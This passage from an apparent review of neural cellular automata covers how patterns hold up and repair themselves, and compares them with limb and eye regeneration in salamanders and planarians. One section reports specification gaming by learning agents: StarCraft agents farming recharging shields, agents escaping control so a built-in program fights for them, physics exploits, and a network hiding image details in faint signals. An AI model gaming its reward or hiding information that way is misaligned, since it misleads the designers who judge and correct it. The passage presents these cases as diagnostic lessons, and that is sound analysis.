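| Grow | 0.00007, 0.00002 | 0.26, 0.34 | 2 of 10 | −46%, −46% |
| Persist | 0.00011, 0.00006 | 0.00065, 0.00009 | 10 of 10 | −7%, +4% |
| Regenerate | 0.00043, 0.00057 | 0.00070, 0.0013 | 10 of 10 | +85%, +99% |

On both pictures, the grow models had the lowest median error at step 96 and the regenerate models had the highest, so a designer who chose by that error would have picked the wrong recipe.

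The limit of 0.15 is generous. A blank grid has an error of only about 0.06 on the flower, although Zuo and colleagues counted dead patterns separately. The two grow models that stayed "on target" had errors of about 0.05. If the limit at step 4,096 were 0.02, as it was at step 96, no grow models would pass, but all ten persist models and eight of the ten regenerate models would. Training for repair may therefore have slightly reduced retention, though a difference of two models out of ten could easily be chance.

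To measure repair, the researchers erased a disc from each picture at step 96 and waited 80 steps. The score is the share of the added error that has disappeared by then:

R = 100 · (error just after damage − error at the end) / (error just after damage − error before damage)

For example, if damage raises the error from 0.001 to 0.041 and the error then falls to 0.007, the score is 100 · 0.034 / 0.040, or 85 percent. A negative score means the picture got worse after the damage. Part of the grow models' −46 percent may be drift that would have happened anyway, since the formula does not subtract the change in an undamaged copy. Drift does not explain why the persist models repaired almost none of the damage on average within the 80 steps, since they kept an undamaged picture intact for thousands of steps.

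### Random updates in training and in use

In the comparison of random and simultaneous updates described earlier, all ten persist models passed with the random mask, and three of ten passed without it. Of the seven that failed, six ended as blank grids and one was alive but deformed. The comparison covers only two pictures and one main training speed, so the gap may not hold in other settings.

At least one failed run found a working rule and then lost it as training continued. The researchers replayed this run and saved the rule after 1,053 rounds of training, which still had an error of 0.016 after 4,096 steps. The final rule, after 8,000 rounds, produced a pattern that died by step 47. One replay cannot show how common this is, but saving and testing intermediate rules takes little work.

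The random mask was not needed after training. All ten models trained with it kept their picture for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at every step.

Sakour (2025), in *Conditional Morphogenesis*, got a different result with an NCA that grows handwritten digits. Switching off the random mask after training blurred the digits' edges. The two findings may not conflict, because Sakour started every training run from the seed and judged the blurring by eye, whereas the models that Zuo's team switched had been trained on their own later states. A designer who plans to change the timing should probably test the particular model.

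Sakour's retention check was also much shorter, ending at step 128, twice the length of a training run. The average squared difference from the picture at step 64 was about 0.03. Sakour calls this a stable equilibrium, but Zuo's grow models show that a rule trained only from the seed can fail much later.

### Small disturbances and the Lyapunov exponent

Instead of running a system for a long time, one could try to predict its stability from its response to a tiny disturbance. The standard measure of this is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. Take two copies of the system whose states differ by a very small distance δ₀. After t steps, the distance between them is roughly:

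δₜ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

If λ is negative, the copies converge and the disturbance dies out. If λ is positive, they move apart, as in a chaotic system. A system with many variables has many exponents, and the largest determines whether small disturbances grow.

Kvalsund and Stovold estimated the Lyapunov exponents of their three lizard models in April 2026. None of the models comes to rest, but none is chaotic. The largest exponent was 0 for the model that follows a closed cycle, because a copy that is slightly ahead on the cycle stays slightly ahead. For the other two models, it was −0.005 and −0.009. At −0.009, a small disturbance halves about every 77 steps.

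The researchers then added faint noise to the living cells of two models, five times each. Both returned to their original internal motion every time. Erasing a disc, however, could leave one of them in a second internal mode that shows the same picture, as described earlier. Erasure had the same effect in the other model, where the second mode was 1.7 units from the original and the runs that ended there were within 0.004 of one another. This close agreement suggests that the second mode is a definite state rather than a repair that stopped at a random point.

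This could not have been predicted from the exponent, which depends only on the immediate surroundings of the attractor and not on the size of the basin. In the program for √2 from the first section, each step near √2 multiplies a small error by 0.984, so λ is about −0.016. The exponent is exactly the same at −√2, and neither value shows which starting guesses lead to the wrong root or make the program diverge.

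Zuo's thirty models make the same point. The researchers added a small disturbance at step 96 and followed it for 64 steps. It typically grew three- to fourfold in the grow models, shrank to a fifth or less in the persist models, and changed little in the regenerate models. By this measure the persist models were the most stable, yet they repaired almost nothing. Five models in which the disturbance grew still counted as on target at step 4,096, and three of them were regenerate models. (Strictly speaking, this is not a Lyapunov exponent, since it covers a short time and a disturbance of finite size.)

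### The state behind the picture

A picture can also look repaired while the repair is still in progress. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance in Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) examined eight lizard models trained with the regenerate recipe and found that the hidden channels kept fluctuating long after the picture had settled. The fluctuations continued even when all cells updated at every step, so the random mask was not the cause. The strongest were about a hundred times the average and usually came from a few small regions near the edges and limbs.

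The researchers repeatedly set every channel to zero within a disc of radius 5. Images of one repair show the lizard growing back over about 45 steps, but the internal state took hundreds of steps to return to its usual range. Cells far from the wound also left their normal state, some only after a delay.

To test whether these distant cells contribute to the repair, Masumori and colleagues let cells update normally inside a circle around the wound and blocked only small updates outside it. The blocked updates had an average size of 0.01 or less, which covers most updates by undamaged cells. Repair was significantly worse at every radius up to 13 cells. At a radius of 14, where the circle contains about 74 percent of the living cells, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

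Masumori and colleagues conclude that the fluctuations help with repair. The experiment shows more directly that repair needs small updates across most of the body. Some of the small updates that the intervention blocks may be ordinary corrections rather than fluctuations. Either way, a test that freezes distant cells to save computation could make a good rule look bad.

When the researchers disturbed each cell separately, the remaining error correlated more strongly with the size of the numbers in the cell's state (0.64) than with how much they fluctuated (0.33). Testing damage at only one convenient spot may therefore give a misleading score, so a test should cover the whole body.

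### Larger damage

A system that can repair damage of one size may fail to repair damage of another. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) trained single automata to produce four or eight textures each, with a few channels in each cell holding a code for the texture. During training, they damaged the textures by filling discs 15 to 25 pixels in radius with random values. They then tested repair on discs 5 to 55 pixels in radius.

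Repair worked for discs of up to 25 pixels and usually for discs of up to 35, which have about twice the area of the largest training disc. Beyond 45 pixels it became unreliable, and some textures settled permanently into a degraded state. A standard measure of visible difference, on which lower is better, was 0.22 for discs within the training range, 0.28 for 35 to 45 pixels and 0.33 for 45 to 55. Catrina and colleagues suggest that the cells in a large hole have too little intact texture within reach to reconstruct what is missing.

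Even good repairs often differed from the original in fine detail. This hardly matters for a texture, where the designer wants a certain kind of surface rather than an exact image, but it would matter for a lizard's eye. Automata that had learned several textures but had not been trained on damage tended to fill a hole with patches of the wrong textures. A test that only checked whether the hole had closed would have missed this error.

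The kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Sakour's digits recovered almost completely after losing half of their active pixels at random, although training had included no damage. Random loss may well be easier to repair than an erased disc, even though it sounds more severe. If each pixel disappears with probability one half, the chance that a pixel in the middle of a stroke loses all eight neighbours is only 1 in 256. Nearly every gap therefore still borders part of the picture, unlike a cell in the middle of an erased disc.

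Damage can also affect something a system has learned after training. In Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *MetaLearnNCA*, one automaton writes a "program" onto a 28-by-28 grid, based on a few labelled characters, and another uses it to recognise new ones. The researchers then put discs of random noise into the stored program, each covering about 6.4 percent of the grid:

| Noise patches | Accuracy |
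|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 81.8% |

The first patch lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the second by another 11.6, so a test with one patch would have underestimated the harm from two. With two patches, results also varied much more between runs, and accuracy fell towards chance as the researchers added more patches. This experiment measures tolerance rather than repair, because the program is frozen after learning and the cells cannot correct it.

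### Growing next to another pattern

Other patterns can disturb a system even if nobody damages it. Zuo's team grew up to sixteen pictures on one grid, 72 cells apart, and typical errors stayed far below the limit at step 96. But in *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) placed two lizard seeds only 6 to 18 cells apart, and the lizards' outlines often broke down and sprouted tumour-like growths.

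Stovold tried to prevent this with an extra "identity" channel. In the control model, the channel was unconstrained. In the fixed-identity model, training required every living cell to hold the value 1.0 there. In the variable-identity model, every living cell had to match the value in its seed, which was 0, 0.5 or 1. Stovold trained all three models on lizards that grew alone, then grew 560 pairs with each model for 1,000 steps, varying the distance between the seeds and the delay before planting the second one.

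Both constrained models behaved more consistently than the control, including the one that gave both lizards the same value in the channel. The improvement therefore probably doesn't come from cells using the channel to tell their own body from another, which was the original idea. The constraint may help simply because it fixes one of the numbers that training normally leaves free.

Some lizards, especially in the variable-identity model, moved out of each other's way and kept their shape, although training had never involved movement. The error measure penalised them because they were no longer in the expected place. This counts as a failure only if the intended target includes a position. Lizards with a seed value of 0 also tended to break up more often. The experiment's main weakness is that Stovold trained only one model of each kind. The 1,680 pairs show how those three models behave,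 but another training run might have produced a more stable control.

### Ageing as a lost goal

In *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) treat the loss of a finished pattern as a model of biological ageing. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find an NCA that grows a smiley face on a 16-by-16 grid in 35 steps. When they ran it for 1,500 steps, the round face survived, but one or both eyes usually disappeared, and occasionally the mouth did too. They propose that a body ages because its cells have completed their goal of building it and have no new one, and that damage speeds ageing up but is not its root cause.

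The researchers then made conditions worse over 1,000 steps. Steadily increasing noise destroyed the face after about 400 steps. When they gradually cut the connections between neighbouring cells, the face survived until about half the connections were gone. Small random changes to the rule did little harm in most runs.

Pio‐Lopez and colleagues could also restore lost features. Whenever fewer than 60 percent of an organ's cells were correct, they reset some cells to their state at step 0. When they reset the whole organ, it dissolved again and needed another reset about 25 steps later. Resetting only the incorrect cells usually stabilised the face after 5 to 15 resets. Also resetting the cells around the eyes reduced this to 5 or 6 on average. They conclude that the tissue keeps a memory of its lost organs.

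The simulation is a good example of poor retention, but "loss of goal-directedness" seems the wrong description. Selection never rewarded the face for lasting beyond step 35, so the cells had no maintenance goal to lose. The score also deducted points whenever no cell changed type between consecutive steps, which discourages a pattern from settling. Zuo's grow models fail in much the same way, and the persist recipe prevents this. Pio‐Lopez and colleagues accept that selection did not cover the later period and argue that evolution similarly prioritizes development over long-term upkeep. That is reasonable, but it makes the finding closer to existing evolutionary theories of ageing than the title suggests.

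The claim that ageing appears "even without noise" is also doubtful. The standard runs added random noise with an amplitude of 0.125 at every update, while the largest change a cell could propose was 1. Running the same rule with the noise set to zero would test the claim directly.

The restoration experiments also involve outside help. The algorithm had evolved a separate starting state for each cell, so resetting a cell gives it information about what belongs at its position. The researchers also had to compare the face with the target to know which cells were wrong. The unchanged rule can still rebuild an eye with this information, but that does not show that the ageing tissue had kept the information.

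*Changes in Regenerative Capacity through Lifespan* reports that regenerative ability declines with age in most organisms studied, while planarians and salamanders, which regenerate extremely well, show hardly any signs of ageing. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler view that animals age because they stop repairing damage.

Measurements of ageing animals suggest that a body can keep returning to its target after a disturbance even when the target itself is bad. Pridham and Rutenberg (2023), in *Network dynamical stability analysis reveals key "mallostatic" natural variables that erode homeostasis*, followed health measurements in mice and humans over time. Most of the underlying variables stayed near a stable equilibrium, but a few drifted towards an equilibrium of ever worse health, which the researchers call mallostasis. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026)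 adds that ageing does not consist only of reversible deviations. If so, restoring a goal would not be enough, because the cells could not undo some of the damage.

Another objection is conceptual. *A Matter of Time* distinguishes an observer's target from an organism's own goal of staying alive, and the smiley face is an observer's target. Its cells need no food and do not die when the eyes vanish.

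### A test procedure

1. **Train several models and test each one.** Even if ten out of ten keep their picture, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.
2. **Set the pass mark in advance.** Use the same mark at the end of training and later, and check that a blank grid would fail it. If the pattern may move or turn, find the best alignment before measuring the error.
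3. **Run undamaged copies for as long as the system will be in use.** Check them at increasing intervals, such as 96, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps, to see whether the error is still rising.
4. **Increase the damage until repair fails.** Start below the size used in training. Try several places, and try scattered losses and noise in the hidden channels as well as erased discs. Run an undamaged copy with the same random choices, so that ordinary drift does not count as failed repair.
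5. **Change the timing.** Update all cells at once, then update them less often than in training, and finally let one side of the grid run more slowly than the other.
6. **Start from states that training never produced.** Examples are two seeds close together, a seed planted beside a finished pattern, and half of one picture joined to half of another.
7. **Record the hidden channels.** After a repair, measure how far the internal state is from its range before the damage. Then damage one copy again as soon as the picture looks whole, and another only after its internal state has settled. If the early copy recovers less well, the first repair was not finished. If a copy settles in a different internal mode, repeat the damage tests from there.

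## Recognising a wrongly specified target

A system can pass every test of retention and repair and still have the wrong target. Its parts may be arranged wrongly, or its objective may reward the wrong thing or cover too few conditions. A system can also maintain one form while intact and rebuild a different one after damage. The remedy depends on which of these faults the system has.

### Sound parts in the wrong places

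A salamander can grow an extra limb from the side of its arm even though none of its cells is faulty. A surgeon removes skin from the anterior side of the upper arm (the side of the first digit), reroutes a nerve to the wound and grafts in skin from the posterior side. Eight of nine such operations produced a limb in *Dorsoventral-mediated Shh induction is required for axolotl limb regeneration* (Yamamoto, Furukawa and colleagues, 2026). None of eight wounds given the nerve but no posterior skin grew a limb. Five formed a bump, and in three the new bud shrank away. Without the rerouted nerve, the wound simply heals (Min and Whited, 2022, *Limb blastema formation*).

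The polar coordinate model, from 1976, explains the extra limb by giving each cell an address. A number from 1 to 12 gives its position around the limb, like the hours on a clock, and a letter gives its distance along the limb. The model has two rules:

- **Shortest intercalation:** when cells with different numbers meet, new cells grow between them and take the missing numbers, going the shorter way round the clock.
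- **Complete circle:** where all twelve numbers form a ring, tissue grows outwards and produces the rest of the limb, down to the digits.

An ordinary amputation leaves a complete circle on the stump, so the limb grows back.

McCusker, Lehrberg and Gardiner (2014), in *Position‐specific induction of ectopic limbs in non‐regenerating blastemas on axolotl forelimbs*, number positions around the arm like a clock face, with the anterior side at 9, the dorsal (upper) side at 12, the posterior side between 2 and 3, and the ventral (lower) side at 5. If a surgeon grafts skin from 3 into a wound at 9, the graft lies between the wound's dorsal edge at 10 and its ventral edge at 8. Growth fills each gap by the shorter way round, adding 11, 12, 1 and 2 between 10 and 3, and 7, 6, 5 and 4 between 8 and 3. Together with the graft's 3 and the arm's 8, 9 and 10, these numbers complete the circle, and a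 limb grows. A graft of anterior skin would leave no numbers to fill in.

The rule does the same thing here as it does after an amputation. It specifies a sequence without gaps, which an arm with two hands can satisfy. The line of cells that had to be half black and half white had the same problem, because a boundary in the wrong place did not make any cell's neighbourhood wrong. The salamander does not fit this explanation perfectly, because the skeleton of the extra limb does not join the bone of the arm.

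McCusker and colleagues tested the model with retinoic acid, which they assumed would reset a wound's cells to about 4 on the clock. If so, extra limbs should grow at wounds whose surroundings are far from 4. The table shows how many wounds formed a bud and how many of those grew one or two whole limbs.

| Side of the arm | Clock number | Steps from 4 | Buds | Buds that grew whole limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
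| Anterior | 9 | 5 | 28 | 10 |
| Dorsal | 12 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Posterior | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Ventral | 5 | 1 | 18 | 0 |

This is good evidence for the model and the assumption about retinoic acid together, though not for either alone.

Other predictions of the model failed. If a surgeon rotates the bud of a regenerating limb by 180 degrees on its stump, the model predicts two extra limbs of normal anatomy at two particular places. *Mechanisms of urodele limb regeneration* (Stocum, 2017) reports that such operations produce up to three extra limbs, in varying places. Some have two dorsal or two ventral sides, and others are part normal and part mirror image or upside down. A rival boundary model predicts most of these forms. It divides the limb's cross-section into four regions and assumes that a limb grows wherever the boundaries between them intersect.

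The complete circle rule was also too strict if it means that nothing can grow from an incomplete circle. *Distal transformation from double-half forearms in the axolotl, Ambystoma mexicanum* (Krasner and Bryant, 1980) describes forearms that were built from two anterior or two posterior halves, which lack many of the numbers, and then amputated. Of 103 such arms, 75 still grew symmetrical structures, with at most three digits, although each arm had started with four. Under the revised rule, only a complete limb needs a complete circle. Identical numbers meet across the middle of a symmetrical stump, so each new level has fewer numbers than the last, until growth stops.

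Held's *Imaginal Discs* lists results from developing fly legs that each model fails to explain. The clock also seems to be a summary of what happens rather than a mechanism. Yamamoto and colleagues found that a limb needs cells from all four sides, as a complete circle would suggest, but that the sides have different roles. *The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which dorsal and ventral cells together allow posterior cells to produce a signal, which then works with one from anterior cells to drive growth.

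A designer can diagnose this kind of failure by repeating the operation with parts that match their surroundings. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this test in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*. They disabled a gene that posterior cells need for their positional memory, a lasting record of where in the body they belong. Grafts of the altered skin produced no limbs in six operations, while normal posterior skin produced three in six. In a second version of the experiment, the altered skin again produced none in six and the normal skin produced five in six. The surgery was the same each time, so the wound alone cannot have caused the extra limbs. If an abnormality appears only where mismatched parts meet, the designer should suspect how the parts are arranged before suspecting the rule they follow.

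### One target for upkeep, another for regrowth

A planarian can keep an organ for months in a place where the organ would not regrow if removed. In *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, Hill and Petersen (2018) inhibited *notum*, a gene that helps set where the head's organs belong. After about 40 days, 129 of 143 worms had a second pair of eyes in front of the first. Both pairs worked, since worms with either pair alone still moved away from light and worms with no eyes did not.

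When the researchers cut out eyes, all 40 of the new front eyes grew back within two weeks, but 37 of the 38 old eyes did not. Some worms had three eyes on each side. When the researchers removed all three from one side, only the front one returned, so the front eyes were not simply suppressing the ones behind.

Hill and Petersen expected the misplaced old eyes to fade away. A planarian replaces all the cells of an eye in about 60 days, so an eye that gets no new cells should not last long. Yet both pairs were still there after 200 days. When the researchers blocked the production of new eye cells, both pairs disappeared within 60 days, so the old eyes must also have been receiving new cells.

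An existing eye can receive new cells even when it is in the wrong place. Stem cells across a broad region of the front of the body produce eye progenitors, immature cells that migrate before they become part of an eye. These progenitors can join any eye within that region, but a new eye forms only at the target site. Inhibiting *notum* moved that site forward but left the old eyes where migrating progenitors could still reach them.

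The eyes compete for a limited supply of cells, as this account predicts. Four-eyed worms had about as many eye cells in total as two-eyed worms, so each eye was smaller. When the researchers removed an old eye, the front eye on the same side grew larger than its counterpart on the other side. Removing a front eye also enlarged the old eye behind it, but by less, probably because the front eye was growing back and using cells again.

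Counting eyes therefore does not show where the worm would regrow them. Several treatments produce extra eyes, but the results of removing eyes differ:

| Gene inhibited | Position of extra eyes | Original eyes that regrew | Extra eyes that regrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| *notum* | In front | 1 of 38 | 40 of 40 |
| *wnt11-6* and *fzd5/8-4* | Behind | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| *ndk* | Behind | Regrew | Did not regrow |
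| *map3k1* | Behind and to the sides | 100% | 50% |

The first three rows come from Hill and Petersen, and the last from Lo and Petersen (2025), *map3k1 suppresses terminal differentiation of migratory eye progenitors in planarian regeneration*. In the first two cases, the target site moved. With *ndk*, it stayed in place, and only the extra eyes could not regrow. With *map3k1*, the original site still worked, but eyes could form over a wider area. Lo and Petersen attribute this to progenitors maturing too early and forming eyes along their route.

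The two targets can differ in untreated worms too. A worm's severed head becomes a small complete worm, but its eyes are at first too far back for its new proportions and take several weeks to reach the right position relative to the brain. When Hill and Petersen removed one eye two or four days after the cut, the replacement grew further forward than the remaining eye, in the position that suited the final proportions. The distance between the two eyes along the body showed how far the site of eye regeneration had moved.

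A system at rest shows only what it maintains. Finding out what it regenerates requires removing a part completely and recording whether and where a replacement forms. Every copy of an organ like the eye should be tested this way, because testing only the front eyes of a *notum* worm would have suggested that regeneration was normal.

### A high score for the wrong behaviour

A system that learns from a score can satisfy its objective completely and still produce the wrong result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, many directly from the researchers involved. Several concern groups of agents.

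In one experiment, a separate agent controlled each soldier in a team playing the video game StarCraft II. The designers wanted the team to defeat its enemies, so they rewarded it for reducing their health or shield points, but some enemies' shields recharge. If such an enemy has 60 health points and 40 shield points, each worth one point of reward, destroying it before its shield recharges earns 100 points. Wearing down the shield three times, letting it recharge in between, earns 120, and the enemy is still there to provide more. The agents learned to do this instead of destroying their enemies.

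A reward for the final result would have prevented that, but it did not prevent another problem in the same game. In early experiments without the intermediate rewards, the researchers saw the score rise and thought the team was learning to fight. When they watched the games, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

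Agents that play against each other can also find loopholes. Two teams learned hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, where the hiders had a head start. The first version had no outer limits, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. After the designers enclosed the area, both teams exploited the simulator's physics. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' defences, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls, where the seekers could not use them.

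A third kind of loophole arises when agents affect one another's scores. In a training method called PAIRED, one program designs tasks for two learners and receives a higher reward the more the first outperforms the second. This is meant to produce tasks that are difficult but possible. In one version, the designing program could apply forces to a simulated robot while a learner controlled it. The designing program seemed to detect which learner was in control, and pushed the second much harder than the first. This widened the gap in their scores without producing useful tasks. The researchers did not establish how the program told the learners apart, so the collection's term "collusion" is an interpretation.

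These anecdotes were selected, so they don't establish how often such failures happen, but they show that a rising score is poor evidence of success. In the shield case, counting destroyed enemies would have exposed the problem. In the case of the built-in program, even the number of victories would have looked fine, so the designers needed a record of who was giving the orders. A useful check is to close the suspected loophole and rerun the trained agents without further training. If the score drops sharply, the agents were relying on the loophole.

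Information that should not be there can also reveal a wrongly specified target. Dharna and colleagues describe a pair of networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into the original photographs. The reconstructions included details that the maps did not appear to contain, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. The first network had hidden these details in the maps as variations too faint to see, and the second had learned to read them. The hidden channels of a neural cellular automaton likewise carry information that someone looking only at the picture would miss.

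Evolved systems can have the same problem. The smiley face in the ageing experiment, for example, lost points for staying still.

### Right until the conditions change

Some targets are correct under the conditions the designer specified and wrong outside them. A cellular automaton trained only from its seed may produce a perfect lizard at step 96 and then keep growing. Suppose its edge moves outwards by one cell every 100 steps. Between steps 64 and 96, when training measures the error, the edge may not move, so the growth adds little or nothing to the error. After another 3,000 steps, a lizard that was 40 cells wide would be 100 cells wide.

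The shield exploit is different because it was already present during training. The lizard shows no fault at the steps checked in training, and the robot controllers that got stuck against real walls had worked in simulation. To tell the two problems apart, the designer can rerun the system under the exact training conditions. If the result is unwanted, the objective is at fault. If the result is good, the designer can change one condition at a time, such as running time, grid size or number of neighbours, until the system fails. The designer can then include that condition in training or keep the system away from it.

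Living tissue also has limits of this kind. Hill and Petersen cut the heads off 68 untreated worms at different distances from the front. Three of the severed heads grew extra eyes, all among the 20 or so cut closest to the front, which had to change their proportions the most. Stocum reports that adult newts regrow a limb accurately after one amputation but that abnormalities become more common with each further amputation, so testing regeneration only once would make it look more reliable than it is.

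### When repair undoes a correction

Strong repair might make a wrong target worse, even though it seems desirable, because the system would also undo the designer's corrections. For example, the thermostat with the lamp beneath it held the hall at 18 degrees instead of 20. If the family brings in a small electric heater, the thermostat turns the main heating down until the hall is back at 18. Moving the lamp brings the hall to 20.

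The planarian experiments support this only in part. An experimenter can almost always return a four-eyed *notum* worm to two eyes by cutting out the old eyes, but not by cutting out the new front eyes, which all grow back. The worm's ability to regenerate is the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the correction agrees with the target site. Surgery alone therefore cannot produce a worm with only its original eyes.

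An incomplete correction is more likely to fail. In the severed heads described above, the eyes were too far back for the new proportions. When Hill and Petersen removed an eye completely, its replacement grew in the better position. An eye they only damaged recovered in its old position, because the remaining tissue could still take in progenitors.

Krasner and Bryant's symmetrical forearms are stronger evidence for the claim. Amputation removed the abnormal hand but left a stump made of two matching halves. Of the 103 arms, 90 then grew either nothing or another symmetrical structure, and only nine grew a normal hand. Krasner and Bryant suggest that the source of the error was gone in these nine, either because the graft had been lost or because the stump had shrunk back to a level with only normal tissue.

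Repeated regeneration can make a wrong result worse. The clearest example comes from double-posterior upper arms, which surgeons build from two posterior halves. If they amputate such an arm as soon as they have built it, a symmetrical limb grows. According to Stocum, amputating that limb a second and third time led to more digits, though this does not happen in every symmetrical limb. If the surgeons wait a few weeks before the first amputation, double-posterior arms regrow much less, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why.

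For neural cellular automata, the claim is plausible but needs a direct test. Models trained on damage restored most of an erased disc, while models trained only to persist restored almost none of it. If the target picture contained a mistake, such as a fifth leg on the lizard, the damage-trained models would probably grow the leg back after someone erased it. A test could train both kinds of model on such a picture, erase the leg and compare what returns. Some runs could erase only half the leg to check whether the remaining half makes a difference, as it did for the planarian eye.

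It seems better to change what a system restores than to weaken its repair. Upkeep alone can preserve a mistake, as in the *notum* worms, whose old eyes lasted for more than 200 days although they could hardly ever regrow. A system that cannot repair itself also loses the parts that the designer got right. After changing what the system restores, the designer can remove the unwanted part completely and wait to see whether it comes back.

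## Rewriting the target that living tissue regenerates

Biologists have used a short drug treatment during regeneration to change what two kinds of animal grow back after later cuts, made when the drug was gone. In planarians, the treatment changes the layout of the whole body, while in the axolotl, a salamander, it changes how cells on one side of a limb behave.

### Two heads in plain water

Gap junctions are small channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between cells. Octanol, an alcohol, blocks them. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues tested octanol on the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. They cut off the worms' heads and tails and, within half an hour, put the remaining trunks into octanol at 127 micromoles per litre. After three days, they moved the trunks to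 spring water. Of nearly 600 trunks examined on day 21, 25 percent had grown a head at each end, 72 percent looked normal, and about 3 percent had no eyes.

Octanol washes out of the worms' tissues within about a day, but the second head is permanent. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the middles in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. This continued for months, until the worms were too small to cut. Two-headed worms that reproduced by splitting in two, as planarians usually do, also stayed two-headed.

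Oviedo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had already described this persistence in 2010. All their treated fragments from just in front of the tail became two-headed, so the proportion of two-headed worms depends on where the fragment comes from. They also got two-headed worms by silencing three genes for gap junction proteins, so octanol probably works by closing these junctions.

### Normal-looking worms with an uncertain future

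Durant's team at first assumed that the drug had not affected the 72 percent of worms that looked normal. They then cut 155 of these worms in plain water, some as late as eight weeks after the treatment, and 23 percent grew a second head.

Durant and colleagues report that the same proportion of these worms grew a second head over several rounds of recutting, which suggests that all the worms were altered and that each cut gives a worm a new chance of growing a second head. If only half had been altered, each with a 46 percent chance, the first recut would still have given the observed 23 percent. But altered worms would then have made up a smaller share of those that still had one head, so the next recut would have given only about 16 percent. Two neighbouring pieces of one treated worm also sometimes turned out differently.

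The target these worms hold therefore consists of two possible anatomies, with fairly stable odds of growing each. This is easy to miss in a small test. If an experimenter cut five of these worms, there would be a 27 percent chance that each would grow only one head.

Durant and colleagues looked for hidden differences in the tails of the normal-looking worms. They found no head tissue there, no activity of the early head gene *ndk*, normal activity of a tail gene, and a normal distribution of dividing stem cells. These checks covered only a few genes, and the researchers accept that other genes could differ.

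They did find a difference in voltage. The inside of a cell is usually electrically negative compared with the outside, and a depolarised cell is less negative than the cells around it. In an untreated worm, a voltage-sensitive dye shows that the head end is depolarised relative to the tail. In the treated worms, the tail was depolarised too. However, the dye reaches only the outermost few layers of cells. The comparison also included only worms that later grew a second head, so it does not establish that voltage could have predicted which worms would grow one.

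### Resetting the worm to one head

If depolarised tissue tends to grow a head, making its membrane voltage more negative might lead it to grow a tail. The drug SCH-28080 makes the voltage more negative by blocking a pump that moves ions across the cell membrane. Durant's team cut 102 two-headed worms and soaked them in the drug, and 34 percent grew back with a single head. These worms stayed single-headed through at least four further rounds of cutting in plain water, without the unpredictable results seen after octanol.

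| Worm that was cut | Treatment | Number of worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol for three days | Nearly 600 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
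| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |

Durant and colleagues propose that a signal normally travels from head to tail through the gap junctions and makes the usual outcome almost certain. In the normal-looking worms, they suggest, the depolarised tail blocks this signal, so head and tail compete at random at each wound after the next cut. However, the outcomes at the two wounds cannot be both independent and equally likely to be head or tail. That would give two heads a quarter of the time, which fits the data, but it would give two tails just as often, and almost every worm had at least one head.

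### Heads like those of other species

Octanol can also change the shape of a head. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (Emmons-Bell, Durant et al., 2015) describes experiments on *Girardia dorotocephala*, a planarian with a pointed head and two long projections beside the eyes. The researchers kept more than 243 fragments in octanol for three days, then in water for seven. Some grew the usual head, while others grew a triangular head like that of *D. japonica*, a round one like that of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, or one with a thick neck and cat-like ears, as in *Polycelis felina*. Hexanol, a similar alcohol that does not effectively block gap junctions, had no such effect.

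The resemblance is less exact than the names suggest. The researchers marked matching points on each head, removed differences in size and orientation, and calculated the average distance between groups. The cat-eared heads matched well, at 0.09 from real *P. felina* and 0.40 from untreated adults of their own species, though only five were measured. The triangular heads were 0.14 from *D. japonica*, but also 0.14 from *G. dorotocephala* heads that had regrown in water, which seem the fairest comparison. The round heads were closer to *D. japonica* (0.17) than to *S. mediterranea* (0.22).

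Internal anatomy provides better support for the round and triangular head shapes. Worms with these heads had brain proportions and stem cell distributions like those of the species they resembled, although each group contained only four to eight worms.

Unlike the second head, the new head shapes did not last. By day 30, triangular heads had become indistinguishable from normal ones, and round heads had become more triangular. Ordinary upkeep was gradually undoing the change without another cut. Octanol had altered the result of one round of regeneration but not the worms' target for head shape. By contrast, upkeep preserved the misplaced eyes described earlier.

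### The Hand2–Shh loop in the axolotl

In the axolotl's arm, Otsuki and colleagues traced positional memory to particular molecules. Hand2 is a protein that controls the activity of other genes, and Shh (Sonic hedgehog) is a protein that cells release as a signal. Together they form a loop:

1. In an uninjured arm, cells on the posterior side (the side of the last digit) make a little Hand2 and no Shh.
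2. After an amputation, their Hand2 level rises. By the seventh day it has more than doubled, and some of the cells begin to release Shh.
3. Shh causes nearby cells in the regenerating bud to make more Hand2.
4. When the limb is complete, the cells stop making Shh. Hand2 falls back to its low level on the posterior side, ready for the next amputation.

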